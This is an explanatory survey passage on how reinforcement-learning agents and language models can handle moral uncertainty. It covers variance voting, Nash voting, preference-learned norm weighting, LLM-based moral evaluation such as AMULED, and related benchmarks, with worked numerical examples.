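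Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning also train agents on several rewards at once. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that separate rewards may produce behaviour that is difficult or impossible to specify with a single number. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, add that an agent with one moral reward can take account of only one kind of moral reason, and can justify an action only on the grounds that it maximised the reward. But methods in this field typically find a set of policies, each of which can do better on one objective only by doing worse on another, and do not determine which policy to use. Ecoffet and Lehman use credences to make that choice.

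If the theories shared a common scale, the agent could add up their scores, weighted by credence, and learn from the total as an ordinary reward. In the classic trolley problem, the agent can let a trolley hit *X* people or switch it to a track where it will hit one. The utilitarian scores are −X for doing nothing and −1 for switching. The deontological scores, which count only harm that the agent causes, are 0 and −1. With five people on the track, the agent switches if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.2. If a programmer writes the deontological score for switching as −10 instead, the threshold rises to about 0.71, although the deontological ranking of the two options is the same.

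### Proportional say

Ecoffet and Lehman therefore propose a principle of proportional say, under which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the size of the numbers it uses. Each theory gets the same voting budget, and votes use up the budget at the same rate for every theory. The program then multiplies each theory's votes by its credence.

If the program multiplied each theory's budget by its credence, the result could depend on how finely someone divides the theories, which is the problem Sophie faced with her two versions of utilitarianism. Suppose that a vote of size *v* uses v² of a theory's budget, that utilitarianism has a credence of 0.6 and deontology 0.4, and that each theory's budget equals its credence. Utilitarianism's largest possible vote is then √0.6, or 0.77, and deontology's is √0.4, or 0.63, so utilitarianism wins. If the designer splits deontology into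 two versions with a credence of 0.2 each, their combined vote is 2 × √0.2, or 0.89, and deontology wins. If the program multiplies the votes by the credences instead, the split makes no difference as long as both versions have the same preferences.

A lottery weighted by credence would also give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, but over many decisions even an improbable theory is likely to be picked at least once. If a theory with a credence of 0.001 favoured shutting down the Internet for ever, an agent that always had this option and held the lottery at each step would have about a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 1,000 steps. Holding the lottery only once would not help much if many developers each deployed agents with their own lotteries.

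### Nash voting

In the first of their two methods, a separate neural network votes on behalf of each theory. At every step it casts a vote of any size for or against each action. The agent takes the action *a* with the highest total

Σᵢ C(i) × vᵢ(s, a)

where C(i) is the credence in theory *i* and vᵢ(s, a) is its vote. The sizes of a network's votes, whether for or against, come out of a budget that has to last for the whole episode. Each network learns to vote so that its own theory scores as well as possible, given how the others vote. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which no network gains by changing its votes alone.

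This works badly when there is a single decision. In the classic trolley problem, there is no later decision to save votes for, so each network uses its whole budget on the action its theory favours. The theory with the higher credence always wins, whether the trolley threatens two people or ten. When Ecoffet and Lehman put two trolley problems in one episode, without refilling the budgets, the number of people in danger began to affect the outcome. If the first problem endangered few people, a network could do better by saving votes for the second.

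Nash voting also ignores compromises. In the double trolley problem, the agent can push a large man onto the track, switch the trolley to a track with two people on it, or do nothing. The scores are:

| | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Switching is second best for both theories when *X* is above 2. Under Nash voting, the agent practically never switches, because the network for the theory with more credence can counter any vote by the other network and get its first choice. However, the agent sometimes compromised when the networks were trained without information about which theory they would face. The researchers did this by adding an artificial third set of preferences during training, which they did not claim represented a real moral view.

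Ecoffet and Lehman mention a further danger that they did not test. A network might gain by steering the agent into situations where the stakes are high for a rival theory, so that the rival uses up its budget.

### Variance voting over many steps

The second method takes away the networks' freedom to vote tactically. A theory's vote is now its Q-value, measured from the average over the available actions and divided by the typical spread of its Q-values. The agent picks the action with the highest total

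Σᵢ C(i) × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ(s) is the average of theory *i*'s Q-values over the actions available in state *s*. To get σᵢ, the program calculates the variance of the theory's Q-values in each state, averages it over the states the agent visits, and takes the square root. The published formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero when a theory's Q-values never differ between actions in the same state.

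MacAskill and colleagues had argued for dividing each theory's values by their spread within a single decision. Ecoffet and Lehman used Nash voting to derive which spread to use for a sequence of decisions. They assumed that votes must reflect a theory's real preferences, so a theory can only shift or rescale its votes. They also assumed that each vote uses up its square from a fixed budget and that the sequence of states is fixed. Under these assumptions, subtracting the average uses the least budget without changing any comparison between actions, and dividing by the spread averaged over the whole sequence gives the largest scale the budget allows.

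In the double trolley problem, this method finds the compromise. One example is a single state with five people on the main track. The two theories' scores happen to have the same spread, about 1.7, so dividing by it does not affect the choice. With equal credences, switching has an average score of −1.5, compared with −2.5 for each alternative. The agent switches whenever its credence in utilitarianism is between 0.25 and 0.75.

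Averaging over states also explains why the agent responds to stakes. If the spread were calculated from a single state with two actions, only credence would count. But *X* varied between 1 and 10 during training, and the spread was an average over these cases. For the choice between the tracks alone, the average spread is about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. The agent then needs a credence in utilitarianism of about 0.84 to switch when two people are in danger, 0.57 for five and 0.37 for ten. How much one emergency counts therefore depends on which others the designer included in training, so an agent trained mainly on large accidents would treat a threat to five people as minor.

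### An option that neither theory wants

Variance voting violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow's theorem gives reason to expect such a flaw, because the method respects unanimous preferences and does not let a single theory decide every outcome. Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrate the violation by adding a "doomsday" action that harms many people. This action is the worst option under both theories and the agent never takes it, but adding it changes which of the other actions the agent chooses.

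The table shows the effect in one state with five people on the track. Each vote is a score minus the average score, divided by the spread of the scores.

| | Switch | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −5 | −300 |
| Deontological score | −1 | 0 | −10 |
| Utilitarian vote without doomsday | 1.00 | −1.00 | |
| Deontological vote without doomsday | −1.00 | 1.00 | |
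| Utilitarian vote with doomsday | 0.72 | 0.69 | −1.41 |
| Deontological vote with doomsday | 0.59 | 0.82 | −1.41 |

Without the doomsday action, the agent switches if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.5. Adding the doomsday action increases the utilitarian spread from 2 to about 140 and the deontological spread from 0.5 to about 4.5. Most of each theory's influence now goes towards opposing doomsday, but the share is larger for utilitarianism. The utilitarian preference for switching over doing nothing therefore shrinks from 2 to 0.03, while the deontological preference for doing nothing shrinks only from 2 to 0.22. The agent now switches only if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 0.89. With a credence of 0.6, it would save the five people if the doomsday action were unavailable, but let them die if that action were available.

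The trained agent averages the spread over many states, so its exact thresholds differ, but its behaviour changed in the same direction. The threshold rises from about 0.57 to 0.89 for five people and from about 0.37 to 0.78 for ten, taking into account that the number of people varies and again counting one choice per episode.

A programmer could remove the doomsday action before the vote, since both theories rank it last. Ecoffet and Lehman reply that even a very small credence in a third theory that favoured doomsday would bring the action back. Nash voting does not have this problem in their test, because its networks need not use votes on an action that no theory favours. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting violates the weak Pareto principle instead, but do not prove this. They do not recommend one method over the other, and expect the better choice to depend on the theories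 and the task.

### How far the trolley experiments go

All these tests took place in small grids where the agent moves one square at a time. The researchers wrote the scores themselves and trained each variant once, for 10 million steps. A single run cannot show how much the results would vary with a different random start. Several experiments, mostly with Nash voting, never stabilized. For these, the researchers published the plot they judged most representative of the equilibrium, instead of the one from the end of training. When an episode contained two double trolley problems, Nash voting was so unstable that they could not tell whether an equilibrium existed.

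Variance voting can also fail to settle on a policy. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a case in which two theories have equal credence and the agent first chooses between two paths. Each path leads to a state that increases the spread of the values assigned by the theory that preferred it, which shrinks that theory's vote. The agent then changes to the other path, where the other theory's vote shrinks and the agent switches back. An agent that took each path half the time would be stable. They outlined a method that might learn such a policy but did not test it.

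The agent receives the designer's credences in the moral theories as an input and trains on many combinations of them, so a designer who changes their mind can enter new credences without retraining the agent. This would be convenient when one agent serves several communities, but the agent cannot determine which credences are reasonable.

### Learning norms from demonstrations and answers

*MORAL* (multi-objective reinforced active learning; Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) replaces hand-written scores with rewards that a program learns from examples. The program first observes demonstrations by several experts and infers a separate reward function to explain each expert's behaviour. It then shows one person pairs of the agent's attempts at the task, asks which is better, and uses the answers to learn how to weight the reward functions.

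It treats the weights as uncertain and updates them with Bayes' rule:

P(w | answers) ∝ P(w) × P(answer 1 | w) × P(answer 2 | w) × …

Here *w* is a possible set of weights, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of each answer. Suppose the program considers only two sets of weights, either 0.8 for fighting a fire and 0.2 for rescuing people or the reverse, and treats them as equally likely. One attempt scores 2 on the fire and 0 on rescue, and another scores 0 and 2. A person whose weights favour rescue would prefer the second attempt with a probability of 77 per cent, and a person with the opposite weights with a probability of 23 per cent. If the person being asked prefers the second attempt, the probability that rescue matters more to them rises from 50 to 77 per cent, and a second answer of the same kind raises it to 92 per cent. The real program considers a continuous range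 of weights and chooses questions whose answers should rule out as much of that range as possible.

In the first test, an agent on a grid of 36 squares had 75 steps to help six lost people and operate a fire extinguisher. Peschl and colleagues wrote the reward for firefighting, and the program learned the norm of helping from 50 demonstrations. It then made 25 queries. They compared the program with an established method that learns one reward from preferences alone.

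| | People saved, out of 6 | Score for fighting the fire | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several rewards | 5.76 | 40.1 | 25 |
| One learned reward | 5.62 | 12.3 | 1,000 |

The second agent saved almost as many people but neglected the fire. The comparison is not quite even, because the first agent also had the demonstrations and the ready-made firefighting reward. The researchers gave the second agent the extra questions to make up for this.

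In the second test, an agent delivered packages on a larger grid where it could also help people and clean dirty tiles. One demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned, but both avoided breaking vases. The researchers then tried to corrupt the agent with answers that always favoured breaking more vases. The agent still broke fewer as training went on, because the answers could only change the balance between two reward functions that both discouraged breaking them. The same limit would preserve any fault that the demonstrators shared. For example, if both had ignored people in wheelchairs, no weighting of their reward functions would be guaranteed to correct that.

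No people took part in either test. The demonstrations came from other trained programs, and the answers to the questions came from a fixed rule, such as preferring whichever attempt saved more people. When the researchers replaced 10 per cent of the answers with random ones, the agent's behaviour moved sharply away from the intended balance. People may be at least as inconsistent, and their errors may not be random.

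The method also does not settle the political question of who should decide how to balance the norms. Several experts can supply norms, but one person's answers determine the balance, so a different respondent could produce a different agent from the same demonstrations.

### Several people with different priorities

*Dynamic value alignment through preference aggregation of multiple objectives* (Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo, 2023) describes a system that lets everyone affected vote while it is running. Its agent controls a simulated traffic light where two roads cross. When the agent's only goal was to minimise the number of times cars stopped, it learned to give one road a permanent green light, so cars on the other road stopped once and never moved again.

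To address this, Korecki and colleagues train a separate neural network for each objective, such as fewer stops or shorter waits. Every five seconds, the drivers approaching the crossing vote for the objective that should control the light for everyone. The program converts each network's Q-values into numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1, multiplies them by the objective's share of the vote, and adds the results across the networks. In another version, the objective with the most votes takes full control. They report better overall results for speeds, stops and waiting times.

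The conversion limits how much influence an objective can have, but that influence still depends on the objective's units. If one network's Q-values for the two signals differ by 0.1, the conversion turns them into about 0.52 and 0.48. Measuring the same objective in units ten times smaller increases the difference to 1 and changes the converted values to about 0.73 and 0.27. Each network also learns as if it alone will control the light from then on, the same assumption that causes the illusion of control in the guard problem.

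Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' program learns a separate policy for each group in a society instead of one compromise policy. While it trains, it keeps collecting the members' comparisons of sequences of actions. The researchers tested it on 15 simulated agents in a firefighting environment and 28 in a driving environment, with ten training runs each.

The firefighting results show why the further questions are useful. A version that learned only from a fixed set of comparisons predicted about 92 per cent of the agents' preferences between new pairs of sequences, compared with 97 per cent for the full method. But policies based on its rewards performed badly, at worst falling 46.7 points short of the best available policy, compared with 0.17 for the full method. A reward function can therefore rank examples well but still lead an agent that maximises it to behave wrongly.

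In the driving environment, the simulated agents had 14 sets of priorities, and the program sorted them into four to six groups. It predicted about 91 per cent of their preferences. This may be accurate enough for recommending a route, but the small differences lost in the sorting could be the ones a minority cares about.

| | Source of the moral judgements | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ecoffet and Lehman | Scores written by the researchers | Trolley problems on small grids |
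| Peschl and colleagues | Trained programs and a fixed answering rule | Two grids |
| Korecki and colleagues | Simulated drivers with fixed preferences | One simulated crossing |
| Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | Simulated agents with known weights | Two small simulated environments |

### Agents that revise their moral priorities

David Abel and colleagues had earlier proposed a simple version of the self-revising agent that Ecoffet and Lehman left to later research. As Knoks and Slavkovik describe it, the agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill three of them, and it can ask a companion. Baking earns 1 point if baking is right, and killing earns 3 if killing is right. If both possibilities are equally likely, a wrong action earns nothing and asking carries no penalty, then baking at once has an expected reward of 0.5, killing at once 1.5, and asking first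 2, so the agent learns to ask. Knoks and Slavkovik object that in one of the two cases the moral policy is still to kill three people. An agent that asks for advice is still limited by the possibilities its designer included and by the quality of the companion's answers.

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) describes an agent that learns from a moral judge who gives reasons. The agent has rules, each linking a fact to a duty, and an order of priority among them. In one example, the agent can wait in front of a bridge or rescue a drowning person, and has no ranking between the two duties. It chooses at random to wait. The judge tells the agent that it should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. The agent already has this rule, so it ranks the rule above the one it followed. If it had lacked the rule, it would have added it.

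This agent can learn a priority from a single correction and cite the reason for it afterwards. It also gives the judge complete authority, so two judges who disagreed would change its rules in opposite directions. An agent with credences could instead treat a correction as evidence and change its priorities gradually.

In recent work by Manel Rodriguez-Soto and others, an agent maximises the reward for its most important value, then the next, and so on. Knoks and Slavkovik point out a further drawback of this fixed order, which is that the right order can depend on the situation. Saving a drowning child should come before keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations the promise may outweigh a concern for someone's welfare. Szabo and Modgil avoid a fixed order by using credences that depend on context, but the adjustments do not accumulate as the machine gains experience.

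None of these agents learns from experience how likely a moral theory is to be correct. This is difficult partly because ordinary rewards contain no evidence about it. An agent can observe how many people a trolley hits, but it can't learn from collisions whether that number should determine the right choice. It would have to learn from human judgements or arguments, and someone would have to specify how much each should change its credences.

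### Beyond small grids

More recent projects use richer environments, usually without credences. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) describes a method that adjusts a trained agent's choices as it plays text-based games, whereas earlier researchers penalised harmful actions during training. The method reduces the number of violations. Because it adjusts separately for different ethical attributes, a designer can change the balance between them without training a new agent, as with the credences in the trolley experiments. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a reward component for each virtue, with minimum levels that a policy would have to meet.

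*MoralReason* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train language models to apply utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics. Part of its moral input comes from real people, who annotated the 680 ambiguous scenarios it starts from. Training rewards the model both for decisions that fit the assigned theory and for reasoning in that theory's terms, with the aim that it will apply the theory to new situations. A designer unsure which theory is right would still need a method such as variance voting to combine the theories' answers.

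*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) finds that rewarding a model for its reasoning can make its verdicts more consistent without improving its moral judgement. In the study, a small language model writes competing arguments about a dilemma from the standpoint of one assigned theory, then judges them in pairs. These judgements provide the reward. A separate program checks that the duties in each dilemma really conflict, since the model could otherwise earn rewards with an easy compromise.

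## Language models as the source of moral evaluations

The agents in the trolley experiments learned from scores that Ecoffet and Lehman had written for each outcome. A designer can write such scores for a trolley and a few tracks, but not for everything a household robot might encounter. Some researchers therefore describe a situation to a large language model, ask what a particular moral theory recommends, and use the answer as that theory's evaluation. The model has learned from a vast range of text, including moral philosophy, so it can respond to situations that its user never foresaw.

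The method also introduces new errors. The model's answers may reflect biases in its training text and may change with the wording of the prompt. The model receives only a description of the situation, so it cannot account for anything the description omits, and it may misunderstand the rest.

### Five moral perspectives from one model

*Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) presents AMULED, a program that uses a language model to retrain a reinforcement-learning agent. Its prompt describes five "moral clusters": consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice ethics. For each situation, the program questions the model once per cluster, telling it to give that cluster a credence of 1 and the others 0. The model explains its reasoning, then gives each available action a probability, with the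 probabilities summing to 1. These are the cluster's "beliefs" about which action is best.

The credences in the prompt therefore only select a perspective. The program accounts for the uncertainty between perspectives later, when it combines the beliefs. The beliefs also don't measure the stakes. A belief of 0.9 means that a cluster clearly favours an action, but it could be 0.9 whether a life or a few minutes' sleep depends on that action.

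Each cluster contains several theories that can disagree. The consequentialist description includes utilitarianism and ethical egoism, which tells each agent to pursue its own interest. The deontological description includes Kant's ethics and obedience to God's commands. The prompt doesn't specify how to resolve conflicts within a cluster, so this is left to the language model.

### Combining the beliefs

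AMULED combines the beliefs with a method from engineering, where it merges readings from several sensors. It first measures how much each pair of clusters disagrees, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D(m₁, m₂) = H((m₁ + m₂) / 2) − ½H(m₁) − ½H(m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are two clusters' beliefs and H is entropy, which is higher the more evenly the belief is spread over the actions. The program then takes these steps:

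1. Average each cluster's divergence from the other four, and take the inverse as its credibility.
2. Multiply the credibility by a factor that increases with the entropy of the cluster's own beliefs, and rescale the results into weights that sum to 1.
3. Average the five sets of beliefs using these weights.
4. Combine this average with itself four times by Dempster's rule, a formula for merging evidence.

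When all belief is assigned to single actions, as here, Dempster's rule multiplies the two beliefs in each action and rescales the products to sum to 1. Combining the averaged beliefs with themselves four times therefore raises each one to the fifth power before rescaling.

Suppose four clusters give action A a belief of 0.8 and action B 0.2, while the fifth gives A 0.2 and B 0.8. The fifth cluster's average divergence is four times that of any other cluster, so its weight is 1/17 and each of the others has a weight of 4/17.

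| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Average with AMULED's weights | 0.765 | 0.235 |
| After Dempster's rule | 0.997 | 0.003 |

One perspective in five strongly favours B, but the result barely reflects this, mostly because the last step treats one average as five independent pieces of evidence. The original answers were not independent either, since they all came from the same language model.

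The second step gives more weight to less decisive perspectives. With four actions and two equally credible clusters, a cluster that spreads its belief evenly across the actions gets four times the weight of one that puts all its belief in a single action. A theory that permits only one action would therefore lose influence because its verdict is clear.

### When the sources conflict sharply

Dempster's rule can give strange results when applied directly to conflicting beliefs. Suppose one theory strongly favours trying again now with the patient who refuses her medicine, and another strongly favours accepting her refusal.

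| | Try again now | Try again later | Accept the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First theory | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Second theory | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AMULED's method | 0.4999 | 0.0002 | 0.4999 |

The products of the beliefs are 0, 0.0001 and 0. Rescaling turns the 0.0001 into 1, so the rule gives a belief of 100 per cent to an action that had a belief of only 1 per cent under each theory. Trying later may be a sensible compromise here. But the rule would give the same result if the middle option were to hide the medicine in her food, which might be almost as bad as the worst option under each theory.

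AMULED avoids this by averaging before it applies the rule. With two theories, it combines the average with itself once, which leaves the two extreme options nearly tied and almost eliminates the middle one. Neither method can identify a good compromise, because the beliefs do not measure how bad each theory's second choice is under that theory.

### Why theories are not sensors

Reducing the weight of an outlier makes sense for sensors that measure the same quantity, like the thermometers in the earlier comparison, because the outlier is probably faulty. Moral theories don't measure a shared quantity, so a theory that differs from four others is not necessarily faulty, and many moral reforms began as minority views.

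Someone who thinks moral theories are rival descriptions of the same moral facts could still treat agreement between them as evidence. But agreement also depends on how a designer divides up the theories. Suppose AMULED's method gives two opposed theories half the weight each. If the designer adds an exact copy of the first, the two copies count as evidence for each other, and the second theory's weight drops to one fifth, compared with one third in a plain average. This is a stronger form of Sophie's problem with the two versions of utilitarianism.

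### Retraining the agent

The agent first learns its ordinary task. The program then trains a copy of it with a new reward:

reward = combined belief in the chosen action − λ × D(new policy, original policy)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two policies choose every action with the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the original policy. Only this penalty preserves performance on the ordinary task, because the second stage does not use that task's reward.

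Suppose the original policy goes right 90 per cent of the time and up 10 per cent, while the combined beliefs are 0.1 for going right and 0.9 for going up. A policy that chooses each direction half the time raises the expected moral reward from 0.18 to 0.50 and the divergence from 0 to 0.51, so the change is worthwhile only if λ is below about 0.63. A designer can therefore make the moral advice decisive or almost irrelevant by changing λ.

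### Babies and grandmothers

Dubey and colleagues tested AMULED on two simulated tasks. In the first, a robot fetches milk by crossing a grid of 64 squares that contains five crying babies and six sleeping ones. Entering a baby's square calms it if it is crying and wakes it if it is sleeping. After retraining, the robot came close to the best possible result on both moral goals, though an agent with a hand-written reward of 1 for each crying baby calmed and −1 for each sleeping baby woken did better.

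Some of the remaining errors came from poor spatial reasoning. The language model would output that a sleeping baby was to the right and that waking it was wrong, but still recommend going right to get closer to the milk, although going up would have brought the robot just as close. A larger model handled a similar prompt better.

In the second task, a car drives along a five-lane road for 300 steps. It should avoid collisions, change lanes as little as possible and rescue grandmothers trapped in traffic, which it does by driving through their position. A hand-written reward of 400 points per rescue and 20 for staying in lane made the agent rescue many grandmothers but also crash and change lanes excessively. AMULED rescued fewer grandmothers and balanced the goals better, but it still had more collisions than the original agent.

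The researchers also compared AMULED with an agent trained on simulated human feedback, which rescued about ten grandmothers on average and had about four collisions. AMULED rescued more, and it also did better than this kind of feedback in the milk task. The feedback came from programmed policies that followed ethical rules written by the researchers, with some randomness, so the result does not show that a language model is a better moral teacher than a person. No people judged the agents' behaviour either. Dubey and colleagues propose user studies and expert reviews as a next step, and recommend the method only for routine, low-stakes tasks with human oversight.

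The tests also provide little evidence about unforeseen cases, which are the main reason for using a language model. The prompt for the milk task states that entering a square wakes or calms a baby and instructs the model to focus on these effects, so the researchers had already identified what mattered morally.

Other comparisons raise doubts about what the five perspectives represent. In the driving task, the consequentialist prompt led the agent to favour staying in lane and to rescue fewer grandmothers than the other prompts did, which is surprising for a theory concerned with results. When the researchers asked the model to act as a "moral agent" without mentioning any cluster, the robot woke more sleeping babies and calmed fewer crying ones than under the clusters.

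AMULED met most of the moral goals better than a majority vote, a plain average or the highest single belief, but the differences varied by task. In the milk task, taking the highest belief gave similar results. Among the language models, GPT-4o-mini did best overall, while the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 did well at driving but did not consistently guide the robot to the milk. All the models date from 2024, and newer ones may make fewer of these spatial errors.

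### A separate model for each theory

An alternative to prompting one model is to train a different model for each theory. Takeshita and colleagues did this in 2023 with three copies of a much smaller language model, DeBERTa. They used parts of ETHICS, a collection of short moral scenarios labelled by online workers. The three models produce their scores in different ways:

- The utilitarian model rates how pleasant a situation is, and its output serves directly as choiceworthiness.
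- The deontological model estimates the probability that an action is permissible for a human being.
- The virtue model picks the most fitting of 695 words for character traits, such as "honest", and uses a dictionary's rating of how positive that word is.

The program rescales the scores and adds them with equal credences. Takeshita and colleagues tested the result on the part of ETHICS that records common moral opinion, which the models had not been trained on.

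| Model | Agreement with common opinion |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 76.5% |
| Deontological | 71.5% |
| Virtue | 77.1% |
| Combined | 82.3% |

Three unrelated classifiers with these accuracies would agree with common opinion about 84 per cent of the time under a simple majority vote, because two correct models often outvote one that is wrong. The improvement therefore does not depend on anything special about moral theories. The test also measures agreement with common opinion, which the system is supposed to be able to correct.

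It is uncertain how well the models represent their theories. The workers who wrote the utilitarian examples considered only the welfare of the person in the sentence, whereas utilitarianism counts everyone affected. In a further test, three doctoral students in philosophy judged 16 pairs of sentences. The combined system matched their judgement in 14 cases, and Delphi, the model trained on everyday moral opinion, matched it in 13. Two of the three students thought neither system would help a non-expert, and all three thought neither would help an expert, because neither gives reasons. Takeshita and colleagues had expected that showing each theory's verdict would serve as an explanation.

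### Automated parliaments

Language models can also write and revise proposals instead of only scoring a fixed list of actions. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler use them this way in their Automated Parliament, a design based on the moral parliament from philosophy. Each delegate represents a theory and consists of three models. A generator writes an answer that fits the theory, a modifier edits other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores answers from 0 to 1.

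The procedure starts with one answer from each generator. The answers then pass around a circle until every other delegate has edited each one. Finally, all the evaluators score every answer, and the parliament picks the answer *A* with the highest total

S(A) = Σⱼ wⱼ × sⱼ(A)

where wⱼ is the credence in theory *j* and sⱼ(A) is its evaluator's score. Training rewards a modifier for edits that fit its own theory and for edits that raise the total. It earns a bonus for producing the highest-scoring answer, but only if its own evaluator's score is above a threshold. The threshold discourages a delegate from pleasing the others by abandoning its theory.

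This could produce compromises that no one had listed as an option, but also contradictory answers. If modifiers may only add text, a deontological delegate cannot repair the answer "pull the lever, sacrificing one life to save five". If they may change anything, a delegate might delete the answer and start again.

Ouwerx and colleagues hope that a parliament will avoid difficult comparisons between theories, but the final choice still depends on such a comparison. The formula for S calculates expected choiceworthiness, which assumes that a score of 0.8 means the same to every evaluator. The editing happens before this step and does not supply a common scale.

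They tested only the evaluators, using the chatbots Claude, Bard and ChatGPT. Each chatbot received 40 example answers with scores chosen by people for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, then scored 20 new answers under each theory. For comparison, the same chatbots received no examples and gave each answer a single score. The table shows the sum of the squared errors.

| | Claude | Bard | ChatGPT |
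|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, no examples | 4.60 | 12.23 | 10.6 |
| Three scores, with examples | 2.98 | 3.39 | 3.78 |

The error fell by 57 per cent on average, but the comparison cannot show how much of the drop was due to the examples and how much to the three scores. Most of the scores people chose were high, so a program that always gave every theory 0.8 would have had an error of 3.66, which is lower than ChatGPT's. The test therefore provides little evidence that the evaluators could tell the theories apart. Nobody tested whether delegates would reach good compromises.

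### Whether moral frameworks improve the answers

All these designs assume that a language model can apply a moral theory when asked. In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) studied the related question of whether naming a moral framework in the prompt leads to better judgements. They tested 12 open models with 3 billion to 123 billion parameters on four collections of labelled moral questions: Value Kaleidoscope, UniMoral, MoralCoT and the deontology part of ETHICS.

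In one question, the model must decide whether the value "right to work" supports or opposes rejecting a job offer at the last minute. The label is "support", because the value includes the freedom to choose one's job. Accuracy on such questions measures whether a model understands what a value implies, which is a narrower skill than deciding what to do.

The researchers compared three types of prompt with one that asked only for an answer. The figures are gains in accuracy, adjusted for differences between models and datasets.

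| Prompt | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Give reasons, then answer | 3.6 |
| Reason with Schwartz's ten values and care ethics | 3.7 |
| Reason from first principles | 7.3 |

Giving the models a moral framework added only 0.1 points to the gain from asking for reasons. The most successful prompt asked the model to identify basic truths about the case and derive an answer from them, without naming a moral theory.

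Chance may also have influenced the choice of framework. Chakraborty and colleagues tested 32 combinations of a value system and an ethical theory on two models and chose the one with the highest average accuracy. The averages ranged only from about 59 to 63 per cent, while a typical combination's results varied by about 8 points across models and datasets. The researchers then used the same four datasets for the main comparison, which would tend to favour the chosen combination.

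A fixed framework may be less useful than one suited to the case. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, let the model choose from 37 "grounds", including ethical theories, ways of handling conflict and approaches to moral uncertainty. The model first selects the relevant grounds, then reasons from them in the user's language. The researchers tested this on three small open models and three sets of questions:

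- MCLASH, with 1,852 situations adapted to six languages and their cultures, asks how a described character would judge an action.
- MMoralExceptQA, also multilingual, asks when it is acceptable to break a rule.
- MoCa, in English, includes cases where the right label is "ambiguous".

The scores below are averages of macro-F1, a measure of accuracy out of 100 that gives each type of answer equal importance.

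| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with grounds | Grounds and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.28 | 56.09 | 59.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.22 | 54.76 | 58.24 |
| Gemma3-4B | 54.08 | 50.62 | 54.71 |

The prompt alone helped one model slightly and made the other two worse. For the training, the researchers generated dilemmas with characters whose priorities determined the expected answer, then trained each model only on its own explanations that reached that answer. On MCLASH, training without the grounds raised the smaller Qwen model's score from 58.81 to 61.37. Adding the grounds raised it to 62.80, a smaller gain than the training gave.

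One of the paper's examples shows why the prompt may fail. An ethics commission reprimanded a fire chief who had thought he could take wood for personal use from trees that off-duty firefighters had cut down. The model had to say whether a character who valued both public ethics and forgiveness would accept punishing him. The expected answer was "ambiguous", but the model answered "yes". It had selected ten grounds but used only two, both about upholding standards. In a sample of English answers, training increased the share of selected grounds that the model used from 52 to 61 per cent. But Lee and colleagues found that a model sometimes mentions more grounds without weighing them against each other, and a decision under moral uncertainty requires weighing conflicting views.

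Prompts about moral uncertainty had mixed effects. Treating it in terms of probabilities produced the largest gain of any ground in English, 9.6 points, but the uncertainty grounds as a group lowered scores in Korean and Chinese. Lee and colleagues attribute the lower scores to Confucian ideas of definite obligations. The study used a single small model and treated language as a stand-in for culture, so differences in how well the model handles each language could also explain them.

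### Tests of larger models

*MoReBench* (2025) examines the reasoning of larger models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fifty-three experts with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. A criterion might require an answer to identify a particular interest or explain a trade-off. A language model then checks which criteria each piece of reasoning meets.

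Scoring the arguments avoids having to decide which answer to a dilemma is correct. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions, and the two groups scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55. Another 150 examples test whether models can reason within five theories: act utilitarianism, Kant's deontology, Aristotle's virtue ethics and two theories based on agreements between people.

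The models reasoned better with some theories, particularly utilitarianism and Kant's deontology, than with others. If a program like AMULED gave all its perspectives equal weight, it would combine stronger reasoning from some theories with weaker reasoning from the rest. Neither a model's size nor its results on mathematics, coding and science tests predicted how well it reasoned about morality, so a designer cannot assume that a more capable model will represent every theory better.

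Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, and such tests can be cheap to repeat. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares the moral judgements of five frontier models with and without extended reasoning. The experiment uses 3,000 queries and costs about $30 to reproduce.

### Uncertainty in Claude's constitution

A developer can also make moral uncertainty part of a model's general character instead of calculating it for each decision. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to approach moral questions with the rigour and humility appropriate to open factual questions, and to keep calibrated confidence across different ethical views instead of committing to one fixed framework. The constitution assigns no credences to ethical theories and gives no formula for combining them, so Claude has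 to weigh them using its own judgement. Anthropic limits that judgement with a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties, and with a strong preference for conventional behaviour.

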